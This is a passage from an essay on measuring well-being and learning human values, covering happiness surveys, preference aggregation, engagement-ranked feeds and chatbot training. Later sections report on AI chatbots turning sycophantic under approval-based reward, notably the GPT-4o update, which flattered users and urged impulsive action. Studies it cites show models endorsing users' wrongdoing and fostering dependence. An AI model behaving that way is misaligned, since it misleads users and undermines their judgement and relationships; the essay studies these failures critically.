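Benjamin and colleagues included a choice between an apple and an orange as a check, because they could think of no reason to choose one over the other except to enjoy it more. Few students gave conflicting answers, and those who did were split almost evenly. This suggests that carelessness does not fully explain the larger gaps elsewhere. Asking the same people both questions may still account for some of the gap, because it can lead them to look for a difference between the questions. When separate groups answered only one question each, the average gap fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

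The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. Among students who expected equal happiness from two options, a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status still helped to predict the choice. But expected happiness was by far the best predictor, accounting for 38 per cent of the variation in choices within scenarios. The other 11 aspects together accounted for 21 per cent when happiness was left out, and adding them to happiness raised the total only to 41 per cent.

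People consistently gave money more weight in their choices than in their predictions of happiness. This matters because economists sometimes use happiness surveys to price things that nobody sells. Suppose a flood lowers people's life satisfaction by 0.2 points, and an extra $10,000 a year raises it by 0.1. The flood would seem to cost each person $20,000 a year. If people's choices gave that money twice as much weight relative to the flood, the same calculation based on their choices would give $10,000.

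The students who would take the practical career may care about more than happiness, or they may be making a mistake. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and co-authors have argued that people in such cases often give too much weight to things they can count, such as pay, and too little to how they will feel. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right. As with Mara's phone, someone has to decide whether one of two conflicting answers is an error.

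In a later study of real decisions, described in UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, the same group surveyed students from 23 American medical schools who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The students predicted how happy and satisfied they would be at each of their top four choices, and these predictions matched their rankings about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Some gave up happiness for prestige, and others for a location their spouse preferred. Benjamin thinks it unlikely that so many future doctors made a mistake about one of the biggest decisions of their lives.

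He is probably right about the spouses, since wanting to please a husband or wife is an ordinary reason to move. But a student who gives up a better job for a spouse's sake may be making a sacrifice. If so, the choice was reasonable, but the student preferred an option that was worse for them.

### Weighing many aspects of life

If people care about more than happiness, a survey could ask about everything they care about and find out how much each thing matters to them. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014) tried this in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*. They compiled 136 aspects of well-being from major works of philosophy, psychology and economics, splitting some broad ideas into smaller ones. Religion, for example, became 15 aspects that non-religious people might also value, such as having people around who share one's beliefs.

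Benjamin and colleagues then asked an online sample of Americans to make a series of imaginary choices, and analysed the answers of 4,608 respondents. Each choice was between two options that differed in two to six randomly selected aspects over the next four years. One option might be slightly better for the respondent's health, and the other much better for their sense of control over their life. Respondents said which they preferred and how strongly. Because a computer assigned the differences at random, the researchers could estimate how much each aspect contributed to people's choices.

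Happiness, life satisfaction and health had some of the largest weights. But several aspects that surveys rarely cover mattered at least as much, including the well-being of one's family, financial and physical security, having a moral and meaningful life, and freedom of choice. In other scenarios, where respondents voted on policies that would affect everyone in the country, political rights and compassion for the poor also received large weights.

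With such weights, a government or an assistant could estimate whether a small change makes someone better off. It would multiply the change in each aspect by its weight and add up the results. Suppose locking Mara's phone at ten raises her sleep by 5 points, lowers her fun by 6 and lowers her sense of control by 4. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1, the total is

3 × 5 - 2 × 6 - 1 × 4 = -1

so the lock makes her slightly worse off. If control had a weight of only 0.5, the total would be +1. The method gives exactly the trade-offs that a plain list of goods leaves out, but the verdict on a close case like Mara's evenings can depend on small errors in the weights. The weights also change with her situation. Once she sleeps well, another point of sleep will be worth less to her, so the formula is reliable only for small changes.

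Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, improved on this design by first asking people to rate many aspects of their lives from 0 to 100. Respondents then chose between small changes from those ratings, such as raising one aspect from 58 to 62 or another from 70 to 75. The researchers collected over a million choices from 3,358 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The main estimates cover 126 aspects and come from the 896 people who answered questions about all of them.

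People gave the most weight to family, money and health. For parents, one point of their children's health was worth about 67 points of an average aspect, while one point of their own life satisfaction was worth only about two. People gave little weight to social status or to public goods that benefit the whole world. They may have been embarrassed to admit wanting status, so the researchers had respondents rate how willing people would be to admit wanting each aspect. These ratings explained about 15 per cent of the variation in the estimates. In a revised version of the paper, Benjamin and colleagues give a range for each aspect, from an estimate that takes the answers at face value to one that probably corrects too much.

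Part of the low weight on life satisfaction may come from the question, so it may be weaker evidence than it looks against using life satisfaction as the only measure of well-being. Respondents had to imagine their satisfaction rising while everything else stayed the same. In real life people usually become more satisfied because something has improved, and an increase with no cause might not seem worth much.

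Children's health raises a more basic problem, because parents want their children to be healthy for the children's sake, and most would want it even if they would never find out. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers distinguish between what people prefer and what is good for them, but expect the difference to be small in their surveys. It could be very large for children's health, their most valued aspect. The 67 points may be a better measure of how much parents love their children than of how much the parents themselves gain. A developer could still use the figure, since an assistant should presumably help with whatever matters to the user, but a philosopher who wants to know what makes the parent's own life go well would have to separate the parent's gain from the parent's love.

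People in the study differed a great deal in what they valued, and much more within groups of similar age, income or sex than between them. An assistant could therefore infer little about Mara's priorities from the fact that she is a 35-year-old woman. Some differences also reflect circumstances more than taste. The older respondents put more weight on physical health, probably because they had less of it. Someone who badly wants more sleep may love sleeping or may have a new baby, and the right help depends on which.

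### Whether the answers are numbers

Much of this research averages people's answers. In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang objected that the answers show only an order. A person who says "very happy" is presumably happier than one who says "pretty happy", but we can't tell from the words by how much. Researchers who score the answers 1, 2 and 3 assume that the steps between them are equal.

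Suppose everyone in group A gives the middle answer on a three-point scale, while half of group B give the lowest answer and half give the highest. The table compares the two groups' averages under three ways of scoring the answers, each of which keeps the answers in the right order.

| Points for the lowest, middle and highest answers | Average of group A | Average of group B | Which group seems happier |
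|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| 0, 5, 12 | 5 | 6 | B |
| 0, 7, 10 | 7 | 5 | A |

The answers don't show which scoring is correct. An assistant would have the same difficulty even if it looked only at Mara's answers. If she rates all her evenings with a book as fine, and rates half her evenings with the phone as wonderful and half as miserable, her ratings don't show which kind of evening is better for her on average.

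If group C has more people than group D at the top of the scale and fewer at the bottom, with the rest in the middle, C ranks higher however the answers are scored. Bond and Lang argue that even this ranking can be wrong, because people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. The "very happy" people in D might be enough happier than those in C to reverse the result. Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and showed that they could reverse the standard findings with assumptions they considered plausible.

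In its 2025 review of the evidence, the OECD sides with the defenders of happiness data and lists several replies:

- Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argued in 2020 that reversing a typical finding requires people to use the scale in a very uneven way, for which there is little evidence.
- Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer suggested in 2023 that response times can help. People who are clearly very happy say so faster than people who are close to the borderline, so the times contain information about differences among people who give the same answer. In their experiment, this information mostly supported the usual methods.
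- Kaiser and Andrew Oswald showed in 2022 that people's answers predict what they do later. They used data on about 700,000 people in Germany, Britain and Australia. The less satisfied people were with a job, a partner or a home, the more likely they were to leave it, and the relationship was close to a straight line.

The first reply protects large differences better than small ones. In the example above, the two groups start out level, so a slightly uneven scale is enough to put either one ahead. The evidence about behaviour is impressive and shows that the answers are informative. It also fits the OECD's finding that low life satisfaction often comes before poor health and trouble at work. But if each extra point of dissatisfaction makes people more likely to quit their jobs by the same amount, the steps are equal as predictors of quitting. To conclude that they are equal steps in well-being,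 we have to assume that people's readiness to leave rises in proportion to how badly off they are. That is plausible, but it uses choices to interpret the answers, and people were asked partly to avoid relying on choices.

A different problem is that people use the same scale differently. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, propose a correction with two parts. A "shifter" captures whether someone tends to give high or low numbers, and a "stretcher" captures how widely they spread their answers. To estimate these, researchers can ask calibration questions that should have the same answer for everyone. Suppose typical respondents rate two such items at 40 and 60, while Mara rates them at 30 and 70. She spreads her answers twice as widely as other people do, so if she rates her life at 80, the corrected figure is

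50 + (80 - 50)/2 = 65

Her friend rates the same two items at 45 and 55, half the usual spread, and her own life at 60. Her corrected figure is 50 + (60 - 50) × 2 = 70, which is higher than Mara's. The correction helps compare people, but it doesn't answer Bond and Lang's objection, because it puts everyone on the typical respondent's scale without showing that the steps on that scale are equal.

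People may also interpret the same survey question differently. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers disagree about whether a typical question measures how life is going now or over a whole lifetime, and whether it covers only the respondent or their family too. According to UCLA Anderson Review, unemployed respondents tended to answer about their present misery, while employed respondents were more likely to have a longer period in mind. Part of the difference between their scores may therefore reflect how they read the question. This kind of error is easier to fix in an interview than in a survey, because the interviewer can ask people what they meant.

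### What people want from AI systems

AI developers need to know what people want from their systems, but economists' surveys weren't designed to find that out. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 English speakers in 75 countries. Respondents imagined they were instructing an AI language model and described in two to five sentences what it should and shouldn't do. A researcher scored each answer +1 if the person wanted a given quality, -1 if they rejected it, and 0 if their view was mixed or unclear.

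Truthfulness was the only quality that more than a quarter of people asked for, at 49 per cent, and even they meant different things by it. Some wanted the system to cite sources, some wanted expert opinions, and some wanted it to include unpopular views. People openly disagreed about whether a system should seem human and how strict its safety restrictions should be. Many also made distinctions that a choice between two answers can't express, such as what the system should do by default and what it should do only on request.

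The answers were quick and averaged about 40 words, so a person who didn't mention truthfulness may still care about it. Classifying them took judgement, and two people who independently coded a sample reached an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The percentages are therefore rough, but coding errors are unlikely to explain the disagreement about what truthfulness means.

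Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale want to show what developers lose by training a single reward function on everyone's ratings, rather than to resolve these disagreements. Suppose half of users want a system to seem human and half want the opposite. Their scores of +1 and -1 average to 0, the same as if nobody cared. A developer who saw only the average might give everyone a slightly human-sounding system that no one asked for.

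Giving each person the system they want works well for tone, but less well for safety restrictions, because a user who turns them off may harm other people. Hannah Rose Kirk and co-authors have proposed letting people adapt a system to their tastes within limits set by the community. Someone still has to combine people's views about where the limits should be.

### From preferences to reasons

Another way to deal with disagreement is to ask people why they want what they want. *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that AI systems and institutions need "thick" models of value, which include the reasons behind a value and how it relates to others. A record of preferences might show that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite. A record that included their reasons would also show that the first group thinks free speech helps people find the truth, and that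 the second wants to protect dignity and safety. The groups could then argue about whether a particular rule serves either purpose, and might find one that serves both.

The paper also criticizes simply writing values down in ordinary language, as developers do when they give a model a list of principles. A word such as "health" can mean many things. A system with a thick model might discover that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. The paper compares thick models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. A thick model would similarly limit what counts as a value and leave people free to choose their own.

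The comparison makes the approach sound more neutral than it is. The model is supposed to separate values that most people would recognise as legitimate, such as love and responsibility, from tastes, fads and addictions. If Mara says that being absorbed in her phone is part of what makes her life worth living, a system that classifies this as an addiction is making a contested value judgment. The paper acknowledges that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

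One of these examples is the "moral graph", which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, three of the main contributors to *Full-Stack Alignment*, described in a 2024 paper called *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* It works in three stages:

1. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI system should respond in a particular situation, such as when someone asks for advice about an abortion. It tries to get past slogans by asking what a person would pay attention to in order to handle the situation well. It then summarises the answer on a card, which the person can correct.
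2. Participants read short stories about someone who used to act on one card's value and now acts on another's. They say whether the person has become wiser.
3. When enough participants agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The arrows form the graph, and a system facing that situation should follow the values they lead to.

Suppose participants are asked how an assistant should respond when Mara opens her feed at eleven at night. One participant might write a card about respecting whatever she chooses, and another might write one about helping her notice whether she is still enjoying herself. If most participants think that someone who moved from the first card to the second had learned something, the assistant would ask Mara how her evening was going. People who wrote the first card might agree, because the second still leaves the choice to her.

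Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. About 89 per cent felt well represented by the process, and about as many thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked at the top, although nobody had decided in advance who counted as an expert.

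This is encouraging, since people on both sides of a bitter argument rarely agree that its outcome was fair. But approval of a process is weak evidence that its results are right, and the participants approved the graph before any powerful system had acted on it. The judgement about wisdom also plays much the same role as the ideal adviser in philosophical theories, because participants are estimating what people would value if they understood more. Asking 500 of them doesn't tell us what "wiser" should mean. One of Carlsmith's worries is that people who have gone through a change will tend to approve of it. This method avoids that problem, because many of those who judge a change haven't gone through it themselves.

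### Combining many people's values

Any method that relies on comparisons can run into an old problem in the theory of voting. Suppose three people rank three values for an assistant:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Freedom | Care | Honesty |
| Ben | Care | Honesty | Freedom |
| Chloe | Honesty | Freedom | Care |

Two of the three put freedom above care, two put care above honesty, and two put honesty above freedom. The majority therefore ranks the values in a circle, although each person's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this in the eighteenth century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about combining rankings of three or more options. Suppose a method works for every possible set of individual rankings and always produces a consistent overall ranking. If it also respects unanimous preferences and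 ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, it must always follow one particular person's ranking.

Many sets of individual rankings produce no circle, so Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent every group from reaching a consistent ranking. The moral graph relies on people mostly agreeing in their judgements about wisdom. Asking them for reasons may make agreement more likely, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it.

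We could also escape the theorem by using more than rankings. If Ana cares intensely about freedom and the others barely mind, adding up the strength of their preferences gives a clear answer. But this requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings, which brings back the problems with survey scales. Benjamin and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by comparing one aspect of life with another for the same person. If a respondent spreads out her ratings by the same amount for every aspect, her trade-offs don't change. But those trade-offs show only what matters most to each person, not whether a gain matters more to Ana than to Ben. Even with a perfect common scale, someone would still have to decide whether a large benefit to one person can outweigh small losses to many.

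A theory of what is good for one person doesn't have to answer these questions. A philosopher can finish an account of Mara's good without saying how to weigh it against Ana's. An assistant that serves only Mara can mostly avoid the issue too, but a developer who trains one system for millions of people can't. Combining values is therefore a part of value learning with no counterpart in the theory of individual well-being, although political philosophers and economists have long worked on it.

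### Deciding which answers to trust

Answers to questions are a form of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too. Anyone who uses them to learn what is good for a person has to assume that people answer sincerely, know themselves fairly well, and were in a suitable state of mind. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin and colleagues assume that the choices people report in abstract scenarios match their true preferences on average, but they acknowledge that this assumption "is surely wrong". They still prefer people's own answers to experts' opinions about what matters in life.

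They also suggest that some of the errors may be useful. An abstract question on a screen may put people in a reflective mood, in which they give less weight to passing emotions and leave out preferences they are ashamed of. Some economists and philosophers think that the preferences people report in this mood are a better guide to welfare than the ones that drive their behaviour. If so, a survey is an easy way to idealise people's preferences. Mara's answers would probably favour the book, since she would be in much the same frame of mind as she is each morning. The economists were arguing about whether that frame of mind deserves more authority.

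Researchers also have to decide what to ask. A list of 126 aspects gives 7,875 possible pairs, and Benjamin and colleagues narrowed that list from more than 2,000. *Full-Stack Alignment* points out that nobody can ask about everything, so choosing the questions already requires some idea of what values are like. For example, to find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer has to know that it shows up in choices between telling the truth and being kind. An assistant that never asked Mara about friendship would not learn how much it matters to her and might then neglect it, as in the models of incomplete proxies.

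An interviewer can follow up on unexpected answers, which makes such omissions less likely. A person who talks to a chatbot about abortion or parenting may mention something that no researcher had listed. But the interview may also create the value it seems to discover, especially if the person had no settled view beforehand and the chatbot suggests an appealing way to phrase one. Short conversations with a chatbot can shift people's moral judgements for weeks, so developers could have a different interviewer ask people the same questions a month or two later. If the answers had changed, that would be a reason not to build a system around the first interview.

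## Deployed systems: feeds and chatbots optimised for clicks and approval

A company that runs a social media feed rarely interviews its users. It has to rank thousands of posts for each person in an instant, so its engineers need a number that a computer can calculate from existing data, such as the chance that Mara will click. When they train the ranking system to raise that number, they make it both the system's objective and the company's working measure of what Mara wants or what is good for her. Feeds and chatbots therefore provide evidence about what happens when a measure of someone's good becomes a target.

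### A well-meaning company that counts clicks

Many people regret the time they spend on feeds. The obvious explanation is that companies earn money from attention and have little reason to care about regret. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) instead imagine a company that only wants to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

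In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each post has probability p of tempting the impulsive self, and if it does, the user moves on to the next post without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that the user may get stuck there.

Suppose that the time Mara spends on one post would be worth 1 to her if she did something else. Posts are worth 1.5 to her on average while she is interested, and her interest lasts for 10 posts on average, so she gains 10 × 0.5 = 5. After that, each further post costs her 1. Temptation keeps her scrolling for another p/(1 - p) posts on average, so a visit is worth

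5 - p/(1 - p)

and lasts for 10 + p/(1 - p) posts.

| The feed | Posts per visit | Value of a visit to Mara |
|---|---|---|
| No tempting posts | 10 | 5 |
| Half the posts are tempting | 11 | 4 |
| Four in five are tempting | 14 | 1 |
| Five in six are tempting | 15 | 0 |
| More than five in six are tempting | 0, because she stops visiting | 0 |
| No tempting posts, but her interest lasts for 14 | 14 | 7 |

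If the company sees Mara's visits grow from 10 posts to 14, it can't tell whether the longer visits are more valuable to her or nearly worthless. If it keeps making the feed more tempting, her visits get longer until they are worth nothing to her, and then she suddenly quits. A volunteer with no profit motive who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank Mara's feed by her past behaviour would run into the same problem.

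Posts that tempt the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If the average value of a post rises by 0.4p, where p is the share of posts that are tempting, a visit is worth 5 + 4p - p/(1 - p). This peaks at 6 when half the posts are tempting and falls to zero when about nine in ten are. Optimising for engagement then raises the value of a visit at first and lowers it later, as with the incomplete proxies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied.

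Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones. Allcott and colleagues made a similar assumption when they estimated how much phone use is due to temptation. Someone who thought that Mara's impulses showed what she really enjoys would read the table differently. The model doesn't settle that dispute, but it shows that good intentions are not enough if the reflective self's preferences are the actual ones. It also suggests that a company could learn more from whether people come back than from how long they stay, because in the model only the reflective self decides whether to visit. Real people often open an app out of habit, so return visits are still an imperfect clue.

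### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what people said they wanted. The algorithm at the time ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

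In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

People wanted the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only slightly more than the most recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets. The gap between what people clicked on and what they said they wanted was clearest in politics. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the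 reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about their opponents. But readers also reported slightly more happiness, as well as more anger, so their clicks were not entirely misleading.

Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by people's answers, giving each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and -1 if they didn't want more. They built a feed from the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets the person had rated. This feed contained less anger, more happiness and fewer tweets attacking a political group.

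But the improvement was one-sided, because people mainly lost tweets from the other side and tweets attacking their own side, while the share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Asking Mara what she wants to see can therefore give her a more pleasant feed in which attacks on the other side are just as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed was much less hostile and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side. This seems a sensible compromise, but the tie-breaking rule came from the researchers' view of what is good for society, not from the users' answers.

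The re-ranking was an exploratory test with a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had already chosen. A platform with millions of tweets might find polite ones from the other side that people would welcome. Milli and colleagues also asked people whether they wanted particular tweets, which is a different question from whether the feed was good for them. Mara could want every tweet in her feed and still wish she had gone to bed instead of reading it.

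### Changing real feeds for six months

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) uses people's surveyed values to set the weights in a feed. In an experiment, 141 participants looked at pairs of feeds made from their own Twitter content and tried to pick the one that followed a particular value. This tests whether people can recognise such a feed, not whether they would be better off using it.

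*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. Most were randomly assigned to one of five new rankings, which a browser extension applied to their feeds from September 2024 to February 2025, and the rest formed a control group. Some rankings moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up the feed, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. Others added news or political posts chosen to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes. Language models and other classifiers judged the posts. The new rankings relied on researchers' ideas about what is good for society rather than on surveys of what each user wanted.

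The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, averaged over all five rankings. The trial found no effect on well-being, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes accounted for most of that decline. People may have found the news upsetting, or missed the posts that the added ones replaced.

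The trial shows that "better for society" and "better for the user" are different targets, since a feed can move towards the first without moving towards the second. The lack of an effect on well-being doesn't show that feeds are harmless or that no ranking could help. The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, and nobody had designed these rankings to improve users' lives.

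### Training a chatbot on approval

A chatbot's developers can't count clicks in quite the same way, but they also need a number. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots widely useful, supplies one in three steps:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer.
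3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The scores reflect which option people picked but not why, like a record of Mara's choices between scrolling and reading. People may have picked an answer because it was correct or because it was flattering.

Companies usually combine several signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weights matter as much as the signals. Suppose an honest answer scores 6 on the main signals and 3 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 4 and 7. If approval has a weight of w and the main signals have a weight of 1 - w, the honest answer gets 6 - 3w and the flattering one gets 4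 + 3w. The flattering answer wins when w is more than a third, even though the definition of a good answer on each signal hasn't changed.

### The GPT-4o update

Something similar seems to have happened to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, when OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

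The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Another change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings signal.

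Before its release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the staff who tried it by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not identify the problem as sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

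By Sunday 27 April, early use had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong with GPT-4o. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It added that no single default personality could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT every week.

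The company then promised to change how it approves updates. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the opinions of people who try a model by hand, and treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to stop a launch even if users seem to like the model. It also planned to let some volunteers try updates early.

People could recognise this mistake without a deep theory of well-being. Hedonists, desire theorists and defenders of objective lists would all object to an adviser who eggs people on when they are angry. Like Mara's friend, the testers felt that something was wrong before they could say what it was. Their judgement was useful because it didn't depend on the measure that had gone wrong. But a vague feeling is hard to act on, and a company that halted a release for every such feeling would release very little.

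Ratings can also go wrong in ways that waiting won't fix. *Who's in Charge?* looked at thumbs ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The share was well below average when there were signs that people had taken on values or actions that were not their own, which suggests that some came to regret it. But it was above average when people had come to hold distorted beliefs, and someone who still believes a flattering falsehood has no reason to rate it down.

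### Flattery and judgement

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case, but chatbots in general tend to take the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models on over 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of people's behaviour. The models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them.

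Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophantic chatbots affect people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to endorse what the person had done or to question it. On a 7-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version were about 1 point more convinced that they were in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. Yet they rated its answers 9 per cent better, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to come back.

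Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral answers as agreement, so their experiments don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In another experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but didn't make them less susceptible.

These results are strong evidence that approval is a poor measure of good advice, but weaker evidence about the user's own good. An apology may mainly benefit the other person, and being told that one is right is pleasant. Still, most people would want to know if they had treated a friend badly, and someone who never finds out may lose the friend. The experiments ended after a single conversation, too early to show a loss that would take months to appear.

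*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) covers a longer period. The study randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters on which they wanted advice. The main result, stated in the title, fits the worry that people who get used to an adviser that always agrees may find real friends hard work.

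According to *Tailored to you* (2026), an earlier study found that people reported acting on a chatbot's advice about health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. In another experiment, however, few people adopted moral advice when the chatbot justified it badly. Such scepticism offers little protection against sycophancy, because people are less likely to look for flaws in an argument that they were right.

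### Loneliness and attachment

Many people also use chatbots for company, which raises the question of how these users are doing after several weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a chatbot's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that acted cold and formal to one that acted very warm and eager for friendship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions and had them chat for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

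At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the difference was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. But people with a warm version were sadder when their conversations ended, by about 6 points, and more interested in AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was not detectably different. Moderately warm versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment.

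Psychologists distinguish between wanting and liking, which helps to explain this. About 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that this happens to one more person for every 23 users given a warm version instead of a cold one. Developers usually collect ratings for training after one conversation. A developer who compared the versions that way would greatly overestimate how much people would like the warm ones a month later.

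Whether this counts as harm depends partly on the theory of well-being. On a simple desire theory, a person who wants the chatbot and gets it is doing well, whereas a hedonist would look at the fading enjoyment. Neither theory implies much benefit here, and people could have used the time for other things. People who talked about their emotions also ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the political conversations did some good and the emotional ones had little effect, but participants were not randomly assigned between those two studies.

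*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another four-week trial, which researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voice styles, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those given a free choice, but less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, though this advantage disappeared among heavy users.

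The trial's best-known finding is that heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, and people who are getting lonelier may talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. The same caution applies to *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people.

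Researchers can test the effects of chatbots by taking them away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in America to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. About 84 per cent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks rather than company.

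Compared with the one-day group, people who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the experiment ended, by 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered the last survey. They did not spend measurably more or less time working. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. But the experiment found no significant effect on their emotional state or wider psychological well-being, and about as many people noticed little change in their social lives as noticed an improvement.

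The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. Everyone in the study was also willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who depend on it more may react differently. Even so, the result is an example of an omitted good. A chatbot that correctly answers Mara's question about a recipe does what she asked. But if she had called her mother instead, they would have talked for ten minutes, and nobody rating the chatbot's answer would think to mark it down for the lost conversation.

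Chatbots can also help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, in one case about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, exchanging daily texts with a randomly chosen student worked better than texting a chatbot. The review also describes a six-week study in which college students with a wellness chatbot ended up with better emotional and general well-being than students without it. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a similar app, which holds brief conversations and suggests research-based coping strategies. These results make it hard to blame chatbots in general, since their effects seem to depend a good deal on what the designers were trying to improve.

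### Wrong measures and wrong incentives

A product may serve people badly because its makers measured the wrong thing, or because they knew better and had a reason to carry on. One way to tell which is to ask whether the company would adopt a better measure if someone gave it one for free. If it would, the failure was one of specification, and a better account of well-being would help. Such an account would not help if the company kept the old measure because the new one cost it money, since that is a failure of incentive.

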